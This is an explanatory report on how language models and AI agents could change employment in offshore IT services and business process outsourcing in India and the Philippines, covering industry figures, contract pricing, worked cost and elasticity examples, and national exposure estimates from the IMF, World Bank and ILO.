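# Offshore IT services and business process outsourcing: exposure to automation by language models

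## What offshore service companies sell and where language models enter the work

Offshore IT services and business process outsourcing (BPO) are two industries in which people in one country do computer and office work for companies in another, richer one. An IT services company builds, runs and maintains software and computer systems for its clients. A BPO company takes over support and office processes such as customer service, billing, insurance claims and payroll. Moving such work to a cheaper country is called offshoring, and bringing it back is called onshoring. India leads the world in IT services, and the Philippines leads in contact centres, whose staff deal with customers by phone, chat and email.

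Almost everything these workers deliver to clients is language, whether a reply, a summary, a completed form or a piece of code. Language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, produce the same things. The export income of both countries therefore depends partly on how clients and suppliers use these models.

*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), written for the World Bank, lists the tasks that companies commonly send abroad and the main reason for each. Cost is the only reason listed for phone calls, live chat, claims processing, medical billing, bug fixes and software testing, while the main reason for cybersecurity and newer technologies is specialised skill. Clients who send work abroad only to save money have little reason to keep doing so once automation can do it as well for less, so calls, claims and testing are the more obvious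 targets.

### The size of the two industries

The most quoted Indian figures come from Nasscom, the technology industry's own association. Its February release, *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), estimated the sector's revenue at $315 billion for FY26, the financial year that ended on 31 March 2026. IT services brought in $149 billion and BPO, which Nasscom calls business process management, $59 billion. The rest came from engineering and research work, software products and hardware, so the total is about 50% larger than IT services and BPO combined. Nasscom's president expected the whole sector to employ 5.95 million people, according to Outlook Business' *Indian tech industry revenues to grow 6.1% to $315 bn in FY26*. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap from the Indian government's policy think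 tank, puts the sector's contribution to India's GDP at nearly 7%.

Estimates of how much of this India exports differ. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, publishes one figure from the balance of payments, the record of India's transactions with other countries, and another from a yearly survey of software exporters. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) gives the first figure and a newer total from Nasscom. IANS's *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (2026) gives the survey figure.

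| Count of India's exports in FY26 | US$ billion | Growth on FY25 |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank, balance of payments (Business Standard) | 203.7 | 12.8% |
| Central bank, exporter survey (IANS) | 221.4 | 8.2% |
| Same survey, plus services from Indian companies' foreign affiliates | 239.3 | 9.5% |
| Nasscom, estimate of February 2026 | 246 | – |
| Nasscom, as reported in November 2026 (Business Standard) | 264.4 | 13.3% |

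The gap between Nasscom's two numbers probably reflects a revision. Nasscom issued the February estimate five weeks before the year closed, and it had already raised its revenue figure for FY25 from $282.6 billion to $297 billion. Measures of growth over the same twelve months range from 8.2% to 13.3%, so a growth rate is hard to interpret unless its series is named. In the central bank's survey, the United States took 54.1% of exports and Europe 31.8%, and suppliers delivered 91.7% of the total away from the client's premises.

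The Philippine industry groups IT services and BPO together under the name IT-BPM. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), from the industry association IBPAP, puts 2025 revenue at $40.3 billion and employment at 1.89 million. Contact centres and other business process services employ 1.68 million of these workers, and information technology and digital services employ 190,000. The Philippine industry depends far more on conversation and clerical work than India's, where computer services make up more than two-thirds of the exports in the central bank's survey.

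IBPAP estimates that the industry makes up about 8% of Philippine GDP, according to *IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025* (2026), a news report from Manila. Its counts may be too high. U, Agner and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* that IBPAP's revenue and employment figures exceed those in the government's annual business survey, possibly because the two cover different firms. They also report that the industry earned a little over $35 billion in 2023, compared with the $37 billion that Filipinos working overseas sent home.

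### How the companies make money

Lower wages offshore mean lower prices for clients. IBPAP reports revenue of $20,100 a year for each full-time worker in contact centres and business processes, which has to cover the worker's pay, the supervisor, the office, the software and the profit. A company that employed someone full-time in its own country at $15 an hour would spend $31,200 a year on the wage alone.

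Indian IT companies lower their costs further through the structure of their teams. They hire large numbers of new graduates, known in India as freshers, to work under a smaller group of experienced engineers, with a few managers on top who deal with the client. The industry calls this the pyramid. In a hypothetical team of ten, one manager costs the company $40,000 a year, three engineers cost $20,000 each and six freshers cost $6,000 each. The average cost is $13,600 a head, compared with $25,000 without the freshers. Freshers also become the next engineers, so a company that stopped hiring them would save on wages immediately but might run short of experienced people some years later.

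Suppliers charge for this work in three main ways. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours worked. Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays a set sum for a defined piece of work, however long it takes. An outcome-based contract ties payment to a result, such as a complaint resolved or an invoice processed.

How a supplier charges matters a great deal once a tool saves labour. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours, the supplier charges $30 an hour and spends $20, and a language model cuts the job to 700 hours, ignoring the cost of the model. If the supplier bills by the hour, its revenue falls from $30,000 to $21,000 and its profit from $10,000 to $7,000. At a fixed price of $30,000, its costs fall from $20,000 to $14,000, and it keeps the saving until the client asks for a lower price at renewal. If the client instead pays $3 for each of 10,000 resolved complaints, the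 supplier makes the same profit as at the fixed price, but only while the complaints stay resolved, because it earns nothing on those the model gets wrong.

Contracts have begun to move away from billing by the hour. KPMG's *The Indian ITBPM sector* (2025), a consultancy briefing from December, describes companies adapting to fixed-price, subscription and usage-based deals. Six months later, KPMG's *The Indian ITBPM sector* (2026) listed as one of the industry's challenges that clients demand pay-for-results terms because AI has raised productivity. NITI Aayog recommends that Indian suppliers make the same change.

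### Global capability centres

Many offshore workers serve their own employer rather than an outside client. They work in global capability centres (GCCs), offshore offices that multinationals own and staff themselves instead of hiring an outsourcing company. JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, employs more than 21,000 people at its Philippine centre, one of about 160 in the country. India has 2,117 GCCs, with around 2.36 million staff and $98.4 billion in revenue, according to Nasscom's *India's GCCs are increasingly leading the AI mandate for global enterprises* (2026). This revenue is largely what parent companies pay their own subsidiaries.

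The boundary with outsourcing is gradual. Nasscom-Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026) describes arrangements ranging from a vendor that owns the entire delivery to an office that belongs wholly to the parent. Build-operate-transfer is an intermediate arrangement in which a vendor sets up the centre, runs it for a time and then hands it to the client. Companies headquartered in the Americas own 63% of India's centres.

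The results of listed outsourcing companies are therefore not enough to separate the effect of AI from the movement of work to other employers in India. If a bank ends its contract with an outsourcing company and hires 500 engineers for its own centre in Hyderabad, the outsourcing company reports lower revenue and needs fewer staff, though India has lost no work. This may be happening on a large scale. Business Standard calculated that the combined revenue of the ten largest listed Indian IT companies equalled 45.8% of the country's software services exports in FY26, down from a peak of 71.9% in FY18. The newspaper named the spread of GCCs as one possible explanation.

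A GCC also has different incentives for using AI, because it has no billable hours to protect and its parent company keeps any savings on labour.

### One complaint and one change request

When a customer in Ohio writes to her broadband company that it has charged her twice, her message may go to a contact centre in Manila that handles the company's customer service. Someone there must read the message and send it to the right queue, which a language model can do alone. A worker then checks the customer's identity, opens her account and looks through the payments. A model can do this alone too if the broadband company has given it access to the billing system, a decision that depends more on security than on the model's ability.

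The next step is to decide whether the company charged the customer twice or the second entry is a bank authorisation that will disappear by itself. A model can settle the clear cases and draft a finding on the others. The worker may grant a refund up to a set limit, above which a supervisor decides. In both cases, the model prepares the refund decision and a person makes it. The model can then draft or send the reply and write the note for the file. A quality team that once listened to a small sample of calls can have a model check every call.

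U and colleagues interviewed Philippine industry experts and officials and reviewed earlier studies. They found a consensus that AI tools can handle customer look-ups, common questions, email, scheduling and data entry. Some of the experts would leave conversations that call for empathy or ethical care to people. The complaint from Ohio might be one of those conversations if the second charge had emptied the customer's account just before the rent was due.

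A software change involves more people. Suppose an Indian IT services company maintains an American insurer's claims system, and the insurer wants the system to accept photographs from a phone.

| Step | Who usually does it | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find out exactly what the insurer wants | Senior engineer or analyst | Draft questions and a specification, which the insurer confirms |
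| Locate the code that must change | Experienced engineer | Do alone |
| Write the new code | Junior engineers, including freshers | Do alone if the specification is clear, otherwise draft |
| Write and run the tests | Testers, many of them junior | Do alone |
| Review the code | Senior engineer | Check for errors before a person approves |
| Release it to the live system | Operations staff and a manager | Draft the release plan, which a person authorises |
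| Watch for faults and repair them | Support engineers, often on shifts | Watch alone and draft repairs |

Freshers (newly hired graduates) do much of the coding and testing, the tasks a language model can do with the least human help. Senior staff work out what the client means and are accountable when the system fails, and a model can take over less of that work. NITI Aayog nonetheless urges Indian companies to build AI into every stage, from requirements to operations, and to aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more. No one has yet demonstrated gains of that size across a whole company.

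### Assistance and automation

A language model can assist or replace the worker in these steps. When it assists, it supplies searches, drafts and suggestions while the worker handles the case. In full automation, the case is handled by an agent, which is a language model with access to software tools and permission to carry out a series of actions on its own. People see only the cases that the agent passes on. NITI Aayog expects suppliers to combine the two approaches in "human + agent" teams. Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe an early move towards "services as software", in which agents deliver the complete outcome that a client used to buy as labour.

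Some workers may lose their jobs even when language models only assist them. If each of 100 workers handles a quarter more complaints, 80 can clear the same queue. The contact centre is still selling people's time in that case. Once an AI agent does the whole job, the contact centre is either selling software or competing with it, and the broadband company may question whether it needs a supplier in Manila.

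As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents for long stretches, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. They still make mistakes, sometimes with complete confidence, which gives clients a reason to keep people in charge of refunds and live systems. Studies from 2023 to 2025 describe earlier tools, so their measurements of assistants are weak evidence about agents that can open the account, issue the refund and close the case. U and colleagues published their list of automatable tasks in April 2025, and most of the firms and workers in Bjurman Bergman and Wang's study, from the same year, used only a fraction of what their tools could do.

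## How automation could raise or lower offshore employment

Automation and assistance both reduce the number of workers that a given amount of work requires. But the amount of work can change too, and so can the share of it that clients send abroad. A simple formula keeps these influences apart:

L = Q × s × (1 − a) / A

L is the number of offshore workers. Q is the total volume of work that clients pay for, at home and abroad, and s is the share they send offshore. Of that offshore work, a is the share that AI completes without human help, and A is the output per worker on the rest. Q is measured in worker-years, where one worker-year is the work one person could do in a year before the AI tools arrived, so A starts at 1.

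Take an invented market of 10,000 worker-years, of which clients send 40% offshore.

| Invented case | Q | s | a | A | Offshore workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 4,000 | – |
| More work, more of it offshore, a quarter automated | 12,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4,050 | +1% |
| The same, with faster workers | 12,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 3,522 | −12% |

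In the second case, growth in demand and in the offshore share slightly more than makes up for the automated quarter of the work, so employment rises a little. In the third case, a 15% productivity gain on the remaining work turns that small rise into a clear fall. The volume of work going offshore grows by 35% in this case, but it would have to grow by 53% to keep all 4,000 workers. If the suppliers run the AI themselves, they deliver about a third more work with about an eighth fewer people.

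These terms correspond roughly to the ones economists use. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect. They describe two effects that work against it. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for tasks people still do when production becomes cheaper, and the reinstatement effect is the creation of new tasks for people by technology. Checking an AI agent's refunds would be one such new task and would add to Q. They measure labour demand by the total wage bill, so a fall in demand could appear as lower pay instead of fewer jobs.

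The formula also treats all workers alike. For software, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) distinguishes three channels, which are the scale of production, the productivity of existing tasks, and how a company divides tasks between junior and senior staff. Because of the third, two suppliers with the same L could offer very different prospects to new graduates.

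### When cheaper work creates jobs

If a tool makes each worker more productive, the work costs less to supply, and clients may buy more of it. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed a similar effect when coal consumption soared even though steam engines had become more efficient (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has applied this idea, known as the Jevons paradox, to Philippine call centres.

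*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives the condition under which higher productivity raises employment. Suppose a worker earns a wage w and produces A units. In a competitive market, the price p is w/A. Customers buy a quantity D(p), so employment is D(p)/A. When A rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% and demand rises by about ε percent, where ε is the demand elasticity. Each unit needs about 1% less labour, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. It grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if ε is below 1.

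Offshore suppliers may not lower their prices by the full saving, so the condition needs one more term. Let φ be the pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches the client: for every 1% fall in the supplier's unit cost, the price falls by φ percent. The price then varies as A^(−φ) and the quantity sold as A^(φε). With the offshore share and the automated share unchanged,

L varies as A^(φε) / A = A^(φε − 1)

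and jobs grow only if φε exceeds 1.

If productivity rises by a hypothetical 15% and suppliers pass the full saving on to clients, employment falls by 6.7% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and rises by 7.2% with an elasticity of 1.5. If suppliers pass on only half the saving, employment falls by 3.4% even with an elasticity of 1.5, and it grows only if the elasticity is above 2. Under a fixed-price contract, clients receive none of the saving until renewal, and the work needs 13% fewer people in the meantime. Clients who press for lower prices reduce their suppliers' margins, but automation can add jobs through higher demand only if prices fall.

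Elasticities also change over time. By Bessen's rough estimates for the United States, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His explanation is that people have many uses for a product, each worth a different amount to them. While the price is high, most of those uses go unmet, so a price cut brings in many buyers. Later, most uses are already met and a price cut adds little demand. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold and consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. In the broadwoven textile industry, the number of production workers later fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

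Demand for cotton and steel is not a direct guide to demand for software or customer support. Many companies probably have software projects that they would start if programming cost less, which would make demand for programming elastic. Customers will not complain more often just because replies cost the company less, but the company could answer faster or open a phone line where it had none, so the elasticity of demand for customer support need not be zero.

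Bessen's result applies to technology that helps workers. When AI replaces them completely, a equals 1 and L is zero however large Q becomes. Bessen thought complete replacement was rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared largely because of automation. He expected AI to remain a partial substitute for another ten or twenty years, but he was writing before language models could handle a case from beginning to end.

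Part of the saving may also go to the company that sells the AI. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country whose businesses buy AI agents from abroad. In the model, the vendor charges its own cost plus a share, set by bargaining, of the difference between that cost and the cost of the human work the agents replace. If the human work costs $1.50, the vendor's cost is $0.30 and its share is one half, the price is $0.90.

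He mainly distinguishes businesses that sell at home from exporters. When local services adopt foreign AI agents, money leaves the country without new export income to cover it, whereas exporters can expand production and earn the foreign currency that the agents cost. In a calculation based on Brazilian accounts, with wages already at the lowest level workers will accept, further adoption by local services lowers the country's value added at constant prices if the vendor's share exceeds about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. The corresponding threshold for exporters is about 0.66.

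That is encouraging for India and the Philippines, but it may be too optimistic. Exporters in the model can expand without lowering the world price, which is doubtful for these two countries because they lead their markets. The model's exporters also deploy the AI agents themselves. If the broadband company buys an agent directly, the supplier in Manila no longer has that business to expand.

### Why low wages delay replacement

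A client or supplier will automate only if it saves money, and the saving depends on how much the human worker costs. Suppose an AI agent costs $1.00 per attempt and resolves 60% of contacts, while a person handles the other 40%. If a person in a hypothetical offshore centre costs $1.50 per contact, using both costs $1.00 + 0.40 × $1.50 = $1.60 per contact, which is more than using people alone. If the person works onshore and costs $5.63 per contact, using both costs $3.25 and saves 42%.

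In general, if the AI costs c per attempt and resolves a share r of contacts, it saves money only when a human costs more than c/r per contact. In this example the threshold is $1.67. The offshore worker costs slightly less than that per contact, and the onshore worker costs far more.

A wage gap between the Philippines and the United States is realistic, although its size varies. Rogelberg gives monthly wages for call-centre workers of about $243 to $1,948 in the Philippines and an average of $2,866 in the United States.

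Modest improvements in the AI reverse the offshore result:

| Hypothetical AI | Offshore mix (human alone: $1.50) | Onshore mix (human alone: $5.63) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 per attempt, resolves 60% | $1.60 | $3.25 |
| $0.60 per attempt, resolves 60% | $1.20 | $2.85 |
| $1.00 per attempt, resolves 80% | $1.30 | $2.13 |

These calculations assume that the contacts left to people cost no more than average. The AI will probably resolve the easy ones, so the remaining contacts would cost more on average, making automation somewhat less attractive.

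Commercial products have already reached this range. Fin, a customer service agent, resolves 76% of queries on average, according to Salesforce (2026), which bought its maker in September. CostBench's *All Intercom Fin Plans & Pricing* lists a price of $0.99 per resolution as of August 2026, with no charge for failures. On those terms, the AI saves money whenever a resolution costs less than a human-handled contact, regardless of its success rate. Fin originally cost $1.90 per resolution, according to Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*. At that price it would have been too expensive for the offshore centre in the example, but at $0.99 it would be worth buying.

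The price of AI could rise again. The research company Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and harder cases to need more computation. At $3, AI would still cost less than the onshore workers in the example but more than the offshore workers, so only the onshore jobs would be at risk. However, Fin's price has fallen so far, and a forecast four years ahead is a weak basis for planning.

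Low wages can delay automation, but they can also make the eventual job losses larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but barely raise productivity. One of their examples is automated customer service as it existed in 2019. They argue that the danger is greatest where wages are low, because replacing a low-paid worker saves little money and so does little to stimulate demand.

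If the AI's price in the invented contact centre falls to $0.85 per attempt and it still resolves 60% of contacts, the average offshore cost per contact falls from $1.50 to $1.45, a saving of 3%. Even with full pass-through and an elasticity of 1.5, volume rises by only 5%, and because people now handle 40% of contacts, human work falls by 58%. Onshore, the same AI cuts the cost per contact from $5.63 to $3.10, so volume more than doubles and human work falls by just 2%. An elasticity of 1.5 is high for customer complaints, so the onshore figure is optimistic. A lower elasticity would make the loss of human work larger both onshore and offshore.

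### Whether the offshore share rises or falls

AI might increase the offshore share of work by making it cheaper to do tasks at a distance. In *Trading Tasks*, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2008) treat production as a set of tasks that companies can place in different countries, and examine how pay in the home country changes as moving a task becomes cheaper. They find that cheaper offshoring raises productivity and can benefit all groups at home, including the workers whose tasks are easiest to move.

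Raymond and Dillon describe how automation could raise offshore employment in software. Engineers abroad have less access to the informal knowledge that colleagues at headquarters pick up from one another. A coding assistant can explain a specification or an unfamiliar system to them, and it can help people with different first languages communicate. Since offshore engineers already cost much less, reducing this disadvantage would make them more attractive to hire.

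Some evidence supports this. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025), in *Research*, compared American and South African workers in experiments and found that generative AI made the foreign workers more interchangeable with the domestic ones by narrowing the perceived gap in quality. In an interview with Rogelberg, the economist Emma Harrington drew a parallel with eBay's automatic translation of listings, which raised international exports by 17.5%. However, translating a listing doesn't replace the goods being sold, whereas language models could replace some of the services that offshore workers provide. Frey (2025), in *Virtual migration*, suggests that AI and remote-work platforms could let people in poorer countries serve customers in rich ones on a scale that reshapes the world economy.

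The opposing argument is that automation could lower offshore employment. A client usually has to write down what it wants and how to check the result before a team on another continent can do the task. Raymond and Dillon point out that such codified tasks may also be the easiest to automate. They add that companies may cut hiring more readily outside their home country, where they face less social pressure and less risk to their reputation. Their test of a shift to India is too imprecise to decide between the two arguments.

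AI also shrinks the saving from offshoring. In the contact-centre example, moving a contact offshore saves $4.13 when people handle every contact. If both sites use an AI that resolves 80% of contacts, the move saves only $0.83, because the wage gap applies only to the one contact in five that people still handle. A client that worries about data security or political pressure might give up $0.83 to keep the work at home. *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026), from the Spanish business school IESE, describes a reversal of offshoring as possible for routine services, depending on how generative AI develops.

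Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, call the net effect of generative AI on outsourcing "theoretically ambiguous". Generative AI can do digital tasks wherever there is an internet connection, which erodes the advantage of low wages, but it may also make foreign workers better at their jobs. They note that cheaper communication spread routine office work around the world in the 1990s and 2000s, and that robots later drew some manufacturing back to rich countries.

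The data come from an online freelance marketplace between January 2022 and December 2024. The study compares skills that AI can largely perform with skills it cannot, before and after the release of ChatGPT. At the average level of exposure, contracts going to developing countries fell by 34%, but there was no significant effect in developed countries. This is a warning for offshore workers, though clients can drop freelancers far more easily than suppliers with multi-year contracts. A lost contract also doesn't necessarily mean that s has fallen. The client may have hired someone closer to home, which would lower s, or given the task to a model, which would raise a instead.

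Both arguments can be true of different steps of the same job. In the insurer's change request, a model could help an engineer in India understand what the insurer wants, but also do the tests that a fresher would have done. A larger offshore share can offset only a limited amount of automation. In the invented market, with Q and A unchanged, clients would have to raise that share from 40% to 53% to offset the automation of a quarter of the work. If AI completed 60%, which is less than Fin's average resolution rate, they would have to send all of their work offshore to keep employment at 4,000 people.

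## Studies of how exposed the work is to AI

How much offshore work AI could complete depends on the tasks in each job. Economists study this with exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The scores show where job losses could occur and how many people work there, but they do not forecast losses, because AI could either take over a high-scoring job or make it easier.

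### From task lists to national figures

Several of the main estimates for India and the Philippines begin with O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes the abilities needed and the working conditions in nearly 1,000 occupations. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses an index that the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans built from O\*NET. For the index, crowd workers rated how closely each of ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, relates to each of 52 human abilities. Oral comprehension, for example, scored 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's exposure, A, is the sum of its ten ratings.

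An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of A over its abilities:

exposure = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

L is how common the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is. If a job needed only oral comprehension (exposure 7, weight L × I = 20) and finger dexterity (exposure 3, weight 5), its score would be (140 + 15) / 25 = 6.2. With the weights swapped, the score would be 3.8.

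To estimate how many workers are exposed, researchers then convert the American occupation codes to international ones and give each worker in a national labour-force survey the score for their occupation. They count the workers who score above a chosen cut-off. Pizzinelli and colleagues put the cut-off at the median occupation, so half of all occupations are highly exposed by definition, but the share of workers above it depends on which jobs people in a country do.

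The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) rates the exposure of tasks to AI, instead of abilities. According to UN News (2025), the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, built the index from nearly 30,000 job descriptions, using worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models. The index sorts occupations into six groups, from no exposure to high exposure.

### The adjustment for complementarity

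Telemarketers and lawyers have similar exposure scores, but an employer could hand a telemarketer's work to AI much more easily. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore add a second score, θ, for complementarity, which is how far an occupation's setting makes AI more likely to assist the worker than to replace them. θ is the average of six components, each rated from 0 to 100, divided by 100.

The paper places lawyers well above telemarketers on θ but prints no value for either, so the ratings below are invented.

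| Component | What raises it | Call-centre agent | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Face-to-face discussion, public speaking | 45 | 80 |
| Responsibility | Answering for results and for others' health | 45 | 40 |
| Physical conditions | Outdoor work, closeness to other people | 45 | 40 |
| Criticality | Costly errors, frequent and free decisions | 60 | 70 |
| Routine | Unstructured work with little automation so far | 35 | 60 |
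| Skills | Long education and training | 40 | 100 |
| θ | | 0.45 | 0.65 |

In its simplest form, the adjustment multiplies exposure by 1 − θ. The paper measures θ from its lowest value, 0.31, so that the least complementary occupation keeps its full score:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

If both occupations start with an exposure score of 6.5, the call-centre agent's adjusted score is 6.5 × 0.86 = 5.59 and the lawyer's is 6.5 × 0.66 = 4.29. The highest θ in the data is 0.78, for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, so the adjustment never removes more than 47% of a score.

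The formula is less exact than it looks. Pizzinelli and colleagues chose 11 of O\*NET's 57 work contexts by their own judgement, added the training requirement and gave the resulting six components equal weight. Training accounts for half of the gap in θ between the invented agent and lawyer. Across real occupations, exposure and θ have a weak positive correlation of 0.17, which becomes −0.21 without the training component. The component is included because long professional training leaves room to teach people to work with AI, but that does not mean the work is harder for AI to do.

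### Estimates for the Philippines and India

In another IMF paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, Cucio and Hennig (2025) applied both scores to the Philippine labour-force survey of October 2022, which covers about 80,000 employed people. They found that 36% of workers were in highly exposed occupations. Of all workers, 22% had highly exposed jobs with high complementarity, such as teachers, managers and civil engineers. The other 14% had highly exposed jobs with low complementarity, such as customer service representatives, accountants and secretaries, and Cucio and Hennig consider them at risk of displacement.

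BPO had the highest proportion of at-risk jobs of any service industry. In the survey category that contains call centres, 73% of workers were contact-centre information clerks, an occupation with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it.

For South Asia, the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) combined the two scores with labour-force surveys from five countries. It classified 22% of jobs as exposed, including 15% that were also complementary. The other 7% were exposed without complementarity, compared with 15% in 25 other emerging and developing economies. South Asia's share is lower because many of its workers do farm or manual jobs, which language models barely affect.

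Estimates of India's exposure vary by study. Pizzinelli and colleagues, using a survey from 2018–19, put 26% of Indian workers in exposed occupations, 14% with high complementarity and 12% with low. In the World Bank's data, India's exposed share is slightly below the regional average, and its exposed jobs are the most complementary in the region. Its at-risk share (exposed jobs with low complementarity) can therefore be no more than about 7%. The World Bank used a later version of the exposure index, based on text and image generation, and Pizzinelli and colleagues had less detailed occupation codes for India than for their other countries. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

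The ILO's estimates of the share of Filipino workers exposed to generative AI have changed little during 2026. In February, BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reported 27.2% of the workforce, or about 12.7 million people. In April, Sinaking's *PHL jobs vulnerable to GenAI estimated at 28%* (2026) reported nearly 28%. The ILO's July brief, *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), gives 28.1%. The group with the highest exposure contains 4.6% of Filipino workers aged 15 to 24 and 3.9% of older ones, so about 4% of the total.

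An IMF slide deck adds a higher estimate for emerging markets as a whole.

| Estimate | Workers covered | Exposed | Narrower risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzinelli and colleagues | India, 2018–19 | 26% | 12% (low complementarity) |
| World Bank | South Asia | 22% | 7% (low complementarity) |
| World Bank | 25 other emerging economies | – | 15% (low complementarity) |
| IMF slides | Emerging markets | 40% | 24% (low complementarity) |
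| Cucio and Hennig | Philippines, 2022 | 36% | 14% (low complementarity) |
| ILO | Philippines, 2023 | 28.1% | about 4% (highest exposure) |
| ILO | Southeast Asia, 2025 | 22.9% | 3.3% (highest exposure) |

### Why the figures differ

The IMF's 14% and the ILO's 4% for the Philippines are compatible because they cover different sets of occupations. The IMF counts occupations with above-median exposure, except those with above-median complementarity. The ILO's top group includes only the occupations in which AI could do or assist the largest share of tasks. The ILO's broader measure counts 22.9% of Southeast Asian workers as exposed, but about three-quarters of them are in occupations with low or moderate exposure.

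The two methods also treat software developers differently. The ILO puts software developers and application programmers in its second-highest group, together with accountants and systems administrators. The World Bank counts software developers among the workers with the most exposure and the least complementarity. Using only the ILO's top group as the number at risk therefore leaves out the developers who produce most of India's software exports.

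The level of detail in the employment data can matter as much as the choice of index. Cucio and Hennig repeated their calculation with coarser ILO data that sort workers into 43 occupations instead of 436. The total exposed share hardly changed, at 37% instead of 36%, but the at-risk share almost doubled, from 14% to 27%. Broad groups such as service and sales workers include both jobs that AI could replace and jobs it could not, but each group gets a single average score, so all its workers fall on the same side of the cut-off.

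### How a small national share can hide an exposed industry

Every percentage in the table is a share of national employment, and offshore services account for only a small part of that employment. Cucio and Hennig estimate that BPO employs about 3% of the Philippine workforce. If 73% of those workers are contact-centre clerks, the clerks make up about 2.2% of all workers and less than a sixth of the at-risk group. However, the industry's revenue equals about 8% of GDP.

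The dilution is greater in a country of India's size. In a hypothetical country with 500 million workers, an export industry of 6 million employs 1.2% of the workforce. Even if every job in it were highly exposed and had low complementarity, the industry would raise the national at-risk share by only 1.2 percentage points, an increase that a few million additional farm workers could hide.

Exposed jobs make up 22% of all jobs in South Asia but account for 42% of wages, according to the World Bank. Exposed jobs that AI could also complement account for 28% of wages, so the remaining exposed jobs, the 7% of all jobs at greatest risk, must account for about 14%. In the region, 60% of formally employed workers are exposed to AI, compared with 17% of informal workers, who make up about nine-tenths of all workers.

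Estimates by industry are more useful for offshore services than national ones. In Philippine finance and insurance, nearly nine in ten roles are exposed on the ILO's measure, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*. The World Bank gives no comparable percentage for Indian outsourcing companies, but it finds that South Asian companies running support functions for foreign clients mainly have back-office, IT and software jobs with high exposure and low complementarity.

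### Who holds the exposed jobs

In the Philippines, women are roughly three to four times as likely as men to work in the jobs the ILO rates as most exposed to generative AI, mainly because more of them do clerical and administrative work. More than 40% of employed Filipino women have jobs with some exposure, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO: Filipino women's jobs face higher exposure to GenAI* (2026).

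Pizzinelli and colleagues found that 24% of employed women in India worked in highly exposed occupations, compared with 28% of men. India was the only one of their six countries where women were less exposed than men, because so many Indian women work in farming. The national average is therefore a poor guide to the exposure of women in outsourcing jobs, such as processing insurance claims in Bengaluru.

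In South Asia, younger workers have lower exposure than older workers on the basic score, partly because many have low-paid jobs that need little education. After the adjustment for complementarity, exposure peaks at ages 21 to 25. Cucio and Hennig found a similar difference in the Philippines, where total exposure varies little by age but older workers hold more of the complementary jobs, such as management. The South Asian peak matters for Indian IT companies because new graduates usually take their first jobs at those ages.

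Education raises both exposure to AI and complementarity with it. In most of the countries that Pizzinelli and colleagues studied, about 90% of workers with a college degree are in highly exposed occupations, but many of these are professional or managerial jobs, which AI is more likely to complement. The World Bank finds that exposure in South Asia, adjusted for complementarity, is highest among moderately educated workers, and that postgraduates score no higher than people in jobs at high-school level. Contact-centre and clerical staff are therefore more vulnerable than the consultants and managers above them, even though all work with language at a computer.

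In Pizzinelli and colleagues' data, highly exposed jobs with high complementarity are mostly at the top of the earnings range, while those with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across it. The people at risk are therefore not mainly the poorest. In the Philippines, the ILO finds the highest average hourly pay in its second-highest exposure group, which includes software developers. Workers who lost these jobs would often lose one of the better wages in the country.

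### How scores age

The index behind the IMF and World Bank estimates was designed for an earlier generation of AI. Its original version covers ten AI applications, including abstract strategy games and real-time video games. The index measures exposure to what Pizzinelli and colleagues call "narrow" AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions. It excludes software that can act autonomously, and an AI agent that opens a customer's account and issues a refund is closer to that kind. The World Bank acknowledges that current indices probably understate exposure.

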